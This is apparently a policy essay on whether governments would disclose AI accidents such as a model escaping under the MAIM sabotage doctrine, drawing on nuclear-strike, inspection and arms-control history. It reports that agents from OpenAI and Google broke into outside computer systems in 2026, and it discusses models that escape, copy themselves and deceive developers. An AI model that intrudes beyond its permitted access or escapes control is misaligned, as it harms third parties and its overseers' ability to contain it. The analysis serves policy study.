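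Iraq had bought its Osirak reactor from France for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, was inspecting it. Israel did not trust the inspections and bombed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and that Israel would have been lost. According to a brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, such attacks can drive a weapons program underground while giving the world a false sense of security. After the raid, Iraq pursued a bomb in secret.

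Syria had told inspectors nothing about its reactor at al-Kibar, which it was building with North Korean help. Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush refused because he expected "severe blowback" from an attack on a sovereign country without warning or announced justification, so Israel bombed it alone. Syria then bulldozed the site, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and Israel did not officially confirm the raid until 2018. Silence may have suited Syria because admitting the loss would have brought pressure to retaliate. A victim of AI sabotage might also stay silent for this reason.

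Israel bombed both reactors, although one was open to inspectors and the other was secret. Each belonged to a state that had fought Israel and that Israel believed wanted a nuclear bomb.

Governments have also come close to attacking and held back. Fuhrmann's history includes these cases:

| When | Considered attacking | Target | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | United States | China | Fear that China would become the fifth nuclear power |
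| 1967 | Egypt | Israel | The crisis that led to the Six-Day War |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | A border crisis |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | Apparent preparations for a nuclear test |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan | Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | Irregularities that inspectors had found |

No accident prompted any of these plans. The North Korean case supports one part of the fear, because the crisis began with something inspectors reported. The crisis ended in a diplomatic deal, and American officials held back partly because they thought the losses from an attack would be too great.

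In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) statistically analyzed all the cases they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Three conditions made this more likely: past violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the target country, and diverging foreign policy interests. The prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and fear of international condemnation apparently did not either.

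In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code, and got the same result for past violent conflict. The estimated effect was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. A positive number means that past conflict makes an attack, or serious talk of one, more likely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is not. The rerun confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether the list of cases is complete.

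The finding on retaliation seems to conflict with Fuhrmann's own case histories, in which the expected consequences helped deter the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and fear of condemnation helped restrain India. This may be partly because the statistics cover strikes that leaders seriously considered as well as those they carried out, and danger may deter leaders from carrying out an attack without stopping them from considering one. The sample also includes only targets without nuclear weapons, so it provides little evidence on whether China or the United States would risk attacking the other.

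*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) applied the pair's earlier results to Iran. They thought a strike less likely than the news coverage implied, mainly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. They also expected a strike to achieve little, since Iran had spread its program over many sites and might have others that nobody knew about. In 2024 Israel and Iran fired directly on each other's territory for the first time, and a year later Israel attacked. The forecast turned out wrong, but only after the main reason for it no longer held.

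In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined whether 16 attacks on nuclear programs from 1942 to 2007 worked. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. The wartime attacks were less effective because they often missed or because the attackers did not know where the important facilities were. The attacks that delayed a bomb came long before the threat was imminent, which is also when international law gives the least justification for attacking.

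If AI follows that pattern, an accident would usually come too late to be a good opportunity for an attack, because a project able to produce a model that escapes and copies itself is already well advanced.

### Libya and other governments that gave up weapons

In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. During the talks, Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Sanctions then ended and diplomatic relations resumed. In March 2011, during an uprising in Libya, the UN Security Council authorized force to protect civilians. The air campaign by NATO and its partners helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry said the earlier deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before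 an invasion.

Libya's disclosure did not provoke the later attack, which came more than seven years afterward and had different causes. Disarmament may have made that attack easier, although Libya had been far from building a bomb. A government can admit an AI accident without disarming. But the most convincing way to reassure a rival is to shut the project down in a way the rival can verify, and officials who remember Libya may fear that this would leave them weaker in a later, unrelated dispute.

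Other disclosures turned out better. In 1993 South Africa revealed that it had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart, and nobody attacked it. In 2013, when the United States was preparing to bomb Syria for using nerve gas, Syria agreed to declare and surrender its chemical weapons, and the United States did not strike. It bombed Syria in 2017 and 2018 in response to new chemical attacks.

### Iran and the inspectors

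Officials deciding whether to disclose an AI accident would probably think first of Iran, where Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that international inspectors had been visiting for years. In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium. After President Donald Trump left the agreement in 2018, Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent needed for weapons, and reduced the inspectors' access. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), Iranian leaders came to think that showing off their program might invite an attack. They quietly continued work related to weapons while trying to lower tensions, and between 2023 and 2025 Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew.

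In the spring of 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, reported that Iran had failed to explain past activities and discrepancies in its nuclear accounts. On June 12 the agency's 35-nation board found Iran in breach of its obligations, for the first time in almost 20 years. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined on June 22.

Iran blamed the IAEA. *UN nuclear chief Grossi denies Iranian blame for war* (Stickings, 2025) reports that the foreign ministry's spokesman called the allegations made at the agency a "final pretext" for the attack, and that the former foreign minister Javad Zarif accused Grossi of complicity in the deaths. Ynet's *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* cites Iranian sources who say that confidential letters to the agency had reached Israel. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged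 leaks to Israel* (2025) quotes an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament as saying that Grossi had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists and that inspectors were spies.

Grossi called it "absolutely absurd" to treat an IAEA report as permission for war. Darya Dolzikova's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, notes that Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for striking. It adds that the same IAEA report had found no credible sign of an ongoing, undeclared and structured nuclear program.

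The timing is only limited evidence of a pretext, because an air campaign on that scale takes far longer than a day to prepare. Chatham House's *Israel's strikes might accelerate Iran's race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) attributes Israel's decision to Iran's weak air defenses after the 2024 strikes and to slow American diplomacy. The board's finding may still have made the attack easier to defend abroad. Dolzikova grants that Iran has a point about the politics, since the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution and the vote was not unanimous, but she considers the underlying report technically sound.

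The evidence that inspectors supplied targets is weaker. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* found nothing concrete in the leaked papers, and The Jerusalem Post said that some were public records of Grossi's visits, though neither outlet is neutral. But Western governments had exposed the Fordow enrichment plant in 2009, and at least some of the scientists Israel killed were well known, including a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* reports nearly 100 cases of states targeting scientists since 1944, so the practice is older than the inspections. Some of what Iran told the agency could still have reached Israel.

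Dolzikova thinks complete openness might not have saved Iran. But she also argues that Iran's restrictions on access had left the agency unable to vouch for the program, and that opacity makes hostile governments more likely to assume the worst. Grossi made a similar point in October 2025, when he told Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster, that he could say Iran had no weapons program because his inspectors had been there, and that doubts would grow if they stayed away.

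The attack made Iran less transparent. According to the IAEA, its inspectors had last checked the stock of more than 400 kilograms of 60 percent uranium a few days before the bombing. Grossi later recounted in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that on the day the bombing began, Iran's foreign minister wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials. Grossi replied that Iran would have to declare any transfer to another site. The agency has not been able to account for the uranium since.

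In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. The conditions for resuming it included assurances about the safety of Iran's facilities and scientists, though it was unclear who could give them. President Masoud Pezeshkian asked his French counterpart what guarantee Iran had that its sites "won't be attacked again, even if we cooperate". During the bombing, Iran had continued to report to the agency on radiation, saying it had not increased outside the three sites that the United States hit. Even under attack, Iran was willing to share safety information that was of little use to its enemies, while it withheld the location of the uranium.

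Nearly the same sequence occurred in February 2026. American and Iranian negotiators met on February 26 without reaching a deal. The next day the IAEA sent its members a confidential report urging Iran to allow inspections, and The Express Tribune (2026) wrote that Washington could use it to argue that Iran was hiding something. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again, beginning the war in which Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Here too the IAEA report is unlikely to have caused the attack, because the United States had already gathered a large fleet in the region, as the Associated Press (2026) reported before the war.

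The Iranian program's opacity probably mattered more this time. Axios' *What to know about Iran's uranium stockpiles* (2026) says that fear of an Iranian bomb drove the strikes, which came after inspectors had been unable to visit the key sites for eight months. But Trump's stated aims went well beyond the nuclear program. According to the Stimson Center, an American think tank, they included destroying Iran's missiles and navy and overthrowing its government or leaders.

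The second war did not clear up what had happened to the uranium. In March, Grossi said some of it might still be at the Natanz site, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran*. By April, American officials said they knew where the most sensitive material was, but the inspectors who had last seen it were much less sure, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Hunt for Iran's Uranium Hindered by Monitoring Disruption* (2026).

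By mid-November 2026 there was still no agreement on inspections in Iran. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refuses to discuss them while the American president threatens further attacks. Iran also complains that the United States is offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program, and asks the agency to keep what it learns confidential. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where one plant near Isfahan is, or whether it holds nuclear material, although Iran declared the plant in 2025. Inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr that autumn.

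Iran and the Western powers each want the other to move first. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said that cooperation with the IAEA could not improve while the situation persisted, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Four days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). They said that the agency had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium for a year and a half, almost exactly the time since the first strikes.

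Iran had no accident to admit, so the closest AI equivalent is a country under inspection whose rival decides that the inspections cannot rule out a dangerous project. After what happened to Iran, such a country has little reason to expect partial openness to protect it, and its rival has good reason to expect an attack to end it. Losing that openness would be worse with an escaped model than with uranium, because the rival would need the attacked country's cooperation to find the copies.

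### Possible counterexamples

Some preventive attacks were launched without good evidence of a hostile program. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that his inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded that month and found no such program. In 1998 American missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan based on a soil sample and other intelligence, but the United States never showed convincingly that the factory made chemical weapons. These attacks are best read as responses to a belief in a hostile program, and a rival's belief is enough to meet the test in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

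Refusing to be open has also led to an attack. In January 1993, Fuhrmann recounts, the United States fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant to punish Iraq for not fully complying with UN inspections. The strike came in the aftermath of a war, and Iraq had accepted the inspections as a condition of the ceasefire.

The best candidate for an attack prompted by an admitted accident is the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988. That July, the American cruiser *Vincennes* had shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The United States admitted the mistake the same day, and Iran promised revenge. Many people suspected Iran of the bombing, but a Scottish court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer. Even if Iran had been involved, the motive would have been revenge for the deaths, not fear of another accident. A government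 would have to consider that motive if its escaped model had killed people abroad, but not if it had stopped the model in time.

An accident can also start a war if it is mistaken for an attack. In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* blew up in the harbor of Havana, then under Spanish rule. A US Navy inquiry blamed a mine, a Spanish inquiry blamed an explosion inside the ship, and by late April the two countries were at war. A Navy study in 1976 concluded that the Spanish explanation was probably right. The parallel with an AI accident is loose, because the United States was both the ship's owner and the victim, and tensions over Cuba were already high. But RAND's players faced the same danger when they did not know who had released the AI agents.

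An apparent accident can turn out to be an attack. Iranian officials first described a July 2020 fire at Natanz as an incident and later as sabotage. If a rival secretly caused an AI accident, the government might disclose it in good faith as its own mistake, and historians would count it as an accident that provoked no attack.

### Why the record is thin and skewed

Events that states hid successfully remain unknown, so the known cases are mostly those in which concealment failed or the government chose to speak. Some of these stayed secret for years. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government admitted this only in 1989. The CIA had learned of a serious accident there years before the public did, but did not disclose it. The Soviet false missile alarm of September 1983, which the duty officer Stanislav Petrov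 correctly judged to be an error, became public only in the 1990s.

The Mayak case suggests that a rival may learn of an accident and see no benefit in mentioning it, let alone in attacking. But a rival that chose covert sabotage would leave just as little trace in the public record.

The cases that governments admit are also a biased sample. If officials speak only when they think it safe, disclosure will look safer than it would have been for the governments that stayed silent. The worst accidents are the hardest to hide, which probably biases the sample the other way. There is no way to tell which bias is larger.

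Most of the governments that admitted accidents had nuclear weapons, while almost all the victims of preventive attacks did not. The peaceful responses to Chernobyl and to India's missile may therefore reflect fear of nuclear war more than tolerance for accidents. Iran is a partial exception. It shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, hours after firing missiles at bases housing American troops. It denied responsibility for three days before admitting it, and the United States did not attack. However, nobody could have mistaken the shootdown for progress toward a new weapon.

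Even without these biases, there would be too few cases to settle much. Take seven accidents that governments admitted within days or weeks: Cosmos 954, the 1979 false alarm, Chernobyl, K-219, the *Vincennes*, the Ukrainian airliner and India's missile. Assume that none led to an attack and that the cases are independent and equally risky. If the chance of an attack after an admission were 35 percent, seven peaceful outcomes in a row would still happen about 5 percent of the time. So by the usual 5 percent standard, these cases rule out only risks above about 35 percent. Ruling out the one-in-eight chance that the officials in the first section feared would take 23 peaceful outcomes in a row.

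The seven cases are at least roughly comparable to the situation of the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, and they favor disclosure. They are much less reassuring for a country that hosts large data centers but has no nuclear weapons and a hostile neighbor, as is true of some Gulf states.

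## How the doctrine and its critics treat transparency

In the historical cases, no government had to admit an accident to a rival that believed in sabotaging reckless projects. If a rival followed MAIM, its response would depend heavily on how the doctrine treats a state that is open about its AI projects.

A transparency measure is a standing arrangement that lets rivals see what a project is doing, such as a monthly inspection of a data center. Disclosure concerns one event, as when a government phones its rival to say that a model has escaped. Inspectors visit well-run projects as well as badly run ones, so a government can let them in without admitting that something went wrong, as it would by making the phone call. In their chapter on deterrence, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend inspections but do not discuss accident reports.

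### Accidents in *Superintelligence Strategy*

The rest of *Superintelligence Strategy* contains no provision for disclosure either, though a few passages come close. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want AI companies to share information about security incidents with one another and with government agencies, but the aim is to counter espionage and theft, and the information would stay within one country. They cite the spread of contamination from Chernobyl beyond Soviet borders to argue for better safeguards, without mentioning Moscow's silence about the accident. They recommend crisis hotlines so that a stray military drone does not start a war, but do not suggest that governments could also use them to report an escaped model.

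The conclusion describes a later period of better relations, in which states might slowly carry out an intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision. The supervisors would presumably see a loss of control as it happened, so no government would have to decide whether to report it. But MAIM is meant for the earlier years, when each state runs its own projects.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang may have left disclosure out because they regard a serious loss of control as irreversible. They write that people who lose control of a recursion cannot go back to a safer configuration, and that once one powerful AI is loose, "there may be no wrestling back control". That view does not account for an accident that engineers have already ended, such as the two-day escape, so a government that held it would have little reason to plan for reporting one.

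They also propose different remedies for different kinds of lost control. If society drifts into depending on AI until people no longer really decide anything, they propose legal duties for AI systems and better forecasting. If somebody releases a dangerous AI agent, they propose nonproliferation, which includes tracking chips, protecting models from theft and building safeguards. Of these losses of control, they assign only the loss of control over a recursion to MAIM. The two-day escape involved no recursion, and they recommend monitoring and containment against accidents that spread uncontrolled AIs. This is the best evidence in the text that they did not intend sabotage as the response to an ordinary escape. However, they also warn that any rival's belief in an unacceptable risk is enough to get a project disabled, and they do not limit that warning to recursions.

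After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear and chemical materials under the Nunn–Lugar program, because nobody would gain if terrorists got them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use this precedent for helping a rival to argue that Washington should urge China to guard its AI chips. The precedent would equally support helping China catch an escaped model, though they do not take the argument that far.

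### The case for inspections

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of a maiming attack gives states the leverage to demand inspections, so they need not rely on spying alone to decide whether an attack is justified. Inspections would also protect harmless facilities. If a rival believed that one of a country's ten largest data centers was running a recursion but did not know which, it might attack several, including some that only run chatbots. If inspectors cleared nine, the rival would have no reason to attack them, but it would know to attack the tenth. Openness after an accident would therefore protect the rest of a country's AI industry better than the company that had the accident.

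Their model for mutual observation is the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* counts it among several abandoned agreements that had made the security environment more predictable, and notes that Russia also suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a nuclear arms treaty, in 2023. Such arrangements tend to lapse when relations are bad, which is when a government would be most afraid to report an accident. Overflights also cannot reveal what software a data center is running.

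Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose AI inspectors that would examine a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating new destabilizing models. Human inspectors could not do this as safely, because they would remember what they saw and might pass it on. Arnold objected in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that these tools did not yet exist and might not exist until AI had passed the critical thresholds. Hendrycks and Khoja replied a month later that verification research had produced an early but promising picture of how such tools could work.

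Even a working AI inspector could tell a rival only part of what it wants to know after an accident. The inspector could confirm that the company's data center had stopped training new models, but it could not rule out surviving copies on rented servers elsewhere. If the accident involved a model that had deceived its developers, the rival would also have more reason to doubt another AI's findings.

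They mention joint off-switches only briefly, as a multilateral alternative to sabotage, and do not explain who would control them. Their chapter on nonproliferation describes chips that stop working unless the supplier regularly renews their authorization, and an off-switch could presumably work the same way. If either government could use it alone, each would be giving the other a means of sabotage. If both had to agree, a state determined to continue could refuse, but this arrangement would work much better after an accident, when the owner also wants to stop the system. If the chips in the rented servers had the same feature, the two governments might even be able to shut down the copies.

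### The circularity objection

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis objects that the argument from leverage is circular. A state can credibly threaten to attack a project for crossing a red line only if it can detect the crossing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect inspections to make this possible, but they also expect the threat of attack to secure the inspections. Suppose China demands access to an American data center and threatens to sabotage any recursion there. If American officials know that China cannot tell a recursion from ordinary work, they can refuse the inspection, let the recursion go ahead and expect no response.

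Abecassis considers two solutions. A state could threaten something it can see, such as ordinary data centers or assets unrelated to AI, until its rival agreed to inspections. He thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would have good reason to resist such blackmail. Any transparency they conceded under pressure would need very close scrutiny before anyone could trust it. He prefers to move the red line back to things outsiders can monitor, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. That would deter a state from beginning frontier AI development at all, and he accepts that it would delay some of the technology's benefits.

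Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by arguing that deterrence can begin with what states can do alone and later develop into international verification. Spying would give states their first view of rivals' AI projects and so make their threats believable, and those threats would lead to inspections. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that the spying would be easy, because a single undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on the AI projects of most companies. If so, states could make believable threats before any inspections, for as long as the companies' security stays poor.

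A voluntary accident report would also break it by giving a rival information it had neither stolen nor extorted. If the rival responded with sabotage, it would teach other governments to withhold their next reports and would have to depend on its spies again.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race, not MAIM, for poor visibility. They think states will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that deterrence supplies one. They add that wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt to AI development unless they could detect and stop violations. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that racing encourages secrecy, since each side wants to keep competitors from copying its research. But MAIM adds another reason for secrecy, because a developer that fears sabotage may want to hide the accident itself, while one that fears only copying can safely let a rival know about the accident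 if it keeps the technical details private.

### Spying and the limits of security

Arnold pointed out that a spy who can monitor a project can also steal from it. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying for the sake of nuclear stability, though botched missions still caused dangerous moments. Arnold doubts that either side would be as tolerant if spies could steal the means to win the race. A detailed accident report carries a similar risk, since it may reveal something about how the developers built the model.

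MAIM's implications for cybersecurity are awkward for developers. *Against racing to AGI* describes five security levels, and a company at the highest could protect itself from the top-priority operations of well-resourced states. In 2025, experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching level 4 or 5 would take much longer than a few months. In his IAPS essay, Delaney advises people who prefer MAIM to stop short of level 5 so that rivals can still see in, though he does not endorse this himself. For people who prefer the race, he suggests hardened data centers, training spread over many sites and a credible threat of severe retaliation.

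Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend something similar to the advice against level 5. They want developers to protect models from terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but not from the most capable states. Shutting out a superpower's spies could take years. American companies could also lose some of their best staff, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most of them. The three also think such measures would increase the risk of escalation.

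A government that followed this advice would have little chance of keeping an accident secret. A rival's spies might read about the escape in the company's internal messages before the company had told its own government. Because the rival might already know, disclosure would reveal less and silence would look more like deceit. The advice makes it easier to decide to disclose, but only by leaving the project open to spying by the rivals the government fears.

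### Hiding progress and hardening sites

Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite strategy, in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation against any maiming attack, harden its AI projects, and deliberately make it hard for rivals to judge how far the projects had progressed or where to strike. They call this risky but say it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory. They also think it is not obviously more dangerous than living under MAIM without agreed red lines. The alternative they describe is cooperative: the United States and China would sign a treaty, improve verification technology and perhaps leave their AI infrastructure vulnerable on purpose.

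A government that kept its AI project secret would have to hide accidents too, because admitting one would reveal how advanced the project was. Hardening, like the resilience measures described earlier, makes disclosure safer. In the earlier numerical example, an attack was worthwhile for the rival after a disclosure. If hardening halved the share of the danger that an attack could remove, the threshold for attacking would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, above the rival's estimate of 0.24, and an attack would no longer be worthwhile.

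Secrecy could undo this benefit. If the rival saw so little of the project that it started with an estimate of 0.15 instead of 0.05, the same disclosure would raise its estimate to about 0.51, and an attack would be worthwhile despite the hardening. The threat of retaliation could deter the attack, since doubling the rival's losses from attacking would raise the threshold to 0.8, but only if the rival believed the threat.

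As described earlier, Hendrycks and Khoja object to hardening and to refusing transparency, essentially because this strategy would be expensive and provocative. In the original paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that underground data centers would take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones, and note that rivals could sabotage them during construction. They propose formal understandings not to build such fortifications, citing as precedent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

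### Why arms control is rare

Refusing inspections, like hiding an accident, is weaker evidence of hostility than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom limit their weapons when doing so would save both money. They argue that fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, since a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side look anywhere. But inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

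An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement.

A simplified version of their model shows how the requirements can conflict. A state is considering whether to build a banned weapon in secret. Count its position as 20 if the agreement continues, 60 if it gets the weapon, and 0 if inspectors catch it and the agreement ends. Each attempt costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of success. If inspectors have a chance τ of catching an attempt that has not yet succeeded, cheating is worth on average

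0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × (1 − τ) × 20 − 1

Cheating is worth less than complying, which has a value of 20, only if τ, the chance that inspectors catch an attempt, is above about 17 percent. If the state could build the weapon faster, with a 20 percent chance of success per attempt, inspectors would need a 44 percent chance of catching it. If any inspections with more than a 30 percent chance of catching an attempt would also reveal enough to make a surprise attack worthwhile, an agreement could work in the slow case but not in the fast one.

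Coe and Vaynman expect rivals to find warships easier to limit than cyber weapons, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, since spies could see them under construction. They could not agree on limits for air forces, partly because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers. An AI data center is as hard to hide as a battleship, but the work inside can change from serving customers to designing new models without any visible change to the building. Rivals could therefore probably agree on limits to computing power more easily than on a ban on recursion, and Abecassis also prefers to draw the line at computing power.

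Iraq shows what can happen when a rival treats secrecy as proof of guilt. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections, mainly at presidential palaces and the offices of the security service that protected Saddam. Inspectors had reason to visit those offices because the service had hidden the weapons programs. But Iraq also had grounds to distrust the inspectors, since the United States was trying to organize Saddam's overthrow and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war. Under Hendrycks and Khoja's test, Iraq's obstruction would have counted as ample confirmation of belligerent intentions.

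The two superpowers found a way around the problem once, during the talks that produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. In the first round, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed inspecting a single missile factory, using a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but not how the other missiles worked. An AI inspector that delivers only a verdict would follow the same principle. The Soviet leadership also changed its mind about inspections after deciding that its generals opposed them largely to hide waste and incompetence, which would embarrass the army but not affect the balance of power. When a company or ministry says the details of an AI accident are too dangerous to share, officials deciding whether to disclose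 it should ask whether disclosure would harm security or only embarrass the organization.

### What an accident report could safely contain

Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of monitoring, and warn that a rival may draw conclusions from them that the government never meant to reveal. An accident report therefore faces the same two requirements as an inspection. It has to say enough for a rival to believe it, without showing where or how to strike. For the two-day escape, the contents might divide like this:

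| Contents | Use to the rival | What they might expose | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model escaped and which outside networks it reached | Searching its own networks | Little, once the escape is over | Full details |
| A way to recognize copies | Finding and deleting them | How the model works | A digital fingerprint of the model's files |
| How the model got out | Fixing the same weakness at home | A way into the company's systems | Full details after the repair |
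| Logs of what the model did | Judging how dangerous it is | How advanced the project is | Review by a body that both sides trust |
| Proof that the project has stopped | Deciding whether an attack would still be worthwhile | The data center's layout and defenses | Power readings that show the site is idle |

The safer versions are weaker evidence. For instance, if a model altered its copies, they would no longer match the fingerprint, and an idle data center doesn't show whether work continues at another site.

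The most convincing detail in a government's accident report may be one that reveals nothing about its own facilities. If a copy of the model reached a server in the rival's country, the government could give the server's address, and the rival's specialists could confirm the escape themselves without learning anything about the company's data center. A government whose model never left the country would have to offer some other proof.

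Coe and Vaynman suggest giving access to a third party that reveals only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust that party to be impartial and to keep its information safe, which would be hard after the CIA's infiltration of the inspections in Iraq and Iran's accusations against its inspectors in 2025. Under the draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues, described earlier, a technical body would instead pass everything it received to Washington and Beijing. Accident reports would be safer to share if such a body first removed the details that could help an attacker.

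Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to make agreements easier, because states can then check compliance without entering each other's territory. They also expect open societies to have less trouble reaching agreements, since rivals already know much of what an inspector would see. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty created by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make arms control possible. States that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. A serious AI accident might create a similar opening by making each side less sure of its assumptions about the other, though her argument is not about accidents.

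### Does MAIM reward or punish a report?

The doctrine can be read as punishing a state that reports its own accident. Under the broad test, an admitted loss of control is strong evidence that a project's risk is unacceptable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not distinguish between an accident a government reports and one a rival uncovers. They propose no protection or help for the reporting state, and recommend that states build up their means of sabotage. They propose measuring the success of deterrence by the number of undisclosed software flaws a state could use to disable a major AI project, but they propose no measure of how much rivals can see of each other's work.

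The doctrine can also be read as rewarding openness. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to accept verification because it lowers the risk of sabotage, and Hendrycks and Khoja treat refusing transparency as a sign of hostility. This suggests that volunteering bad news should count in a state's favor. A government that reports an accident and pauses the project also behaves unlike a state racing for dominance. Because the doctrine's proponents recommend escalating in steps, a rival would first demand information, some of which the report would already have supplied.

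The reading that the doctrine punishes disclosure fits the text better in the most important case, a secret project that has just had an accident. The government benefits from reporting only if a frightened rival interprets the report generously, while fear alone is enough for the rival to punish it. The government may also do better by staying silent. Suppose an inspection after a report does the government 10 units of harm, and sabotage by a rival that discovers a hidden accident does 40. If the chance of discovery is one in five, hiding the accident does 8 units of harm on average, so the government will hide it. Reporting becomes the better choice if the chance of discovery rises above one in four, or if the harm from the rival's response to a report falls below 8 units.

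Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend regular inspections, which would make a hidden accident more likely to be discovered. They do not propose a promise to treat reported accidents more leniently than hidden ones, which would make reporting less risky. Nothing in MAIM rules out such a promise, and it could be more believable between rivals that already inspected each other's projects, because they could check that a report was complete.

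## AI incidents disclosed in 2026 and the US–China warning channel

When Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their doctrine in March 2025, an AI system getting loose was still mostly hypothetical. By the end of 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Google had broken into other organizations' computers at least three times, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

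### Three intrusions

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a report on the incident and allowed an outside investigation (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). It also reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most powerful AI models. The AI Office judged that report insufficient and opened its own investigation.

EU law may not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. Developers must report "serious incidents", a term that covers deaths, injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The intrusion arguably caused none of these. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. OpenAI may therefore have brought an investigation on itself by reporting voluntarily. The AI Office complained that OpenAI had told it too little,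 but another company's lawyers could still conclude that reporting nothing is safer.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. This happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any individual patient's records. The company waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox.

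In the third case, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

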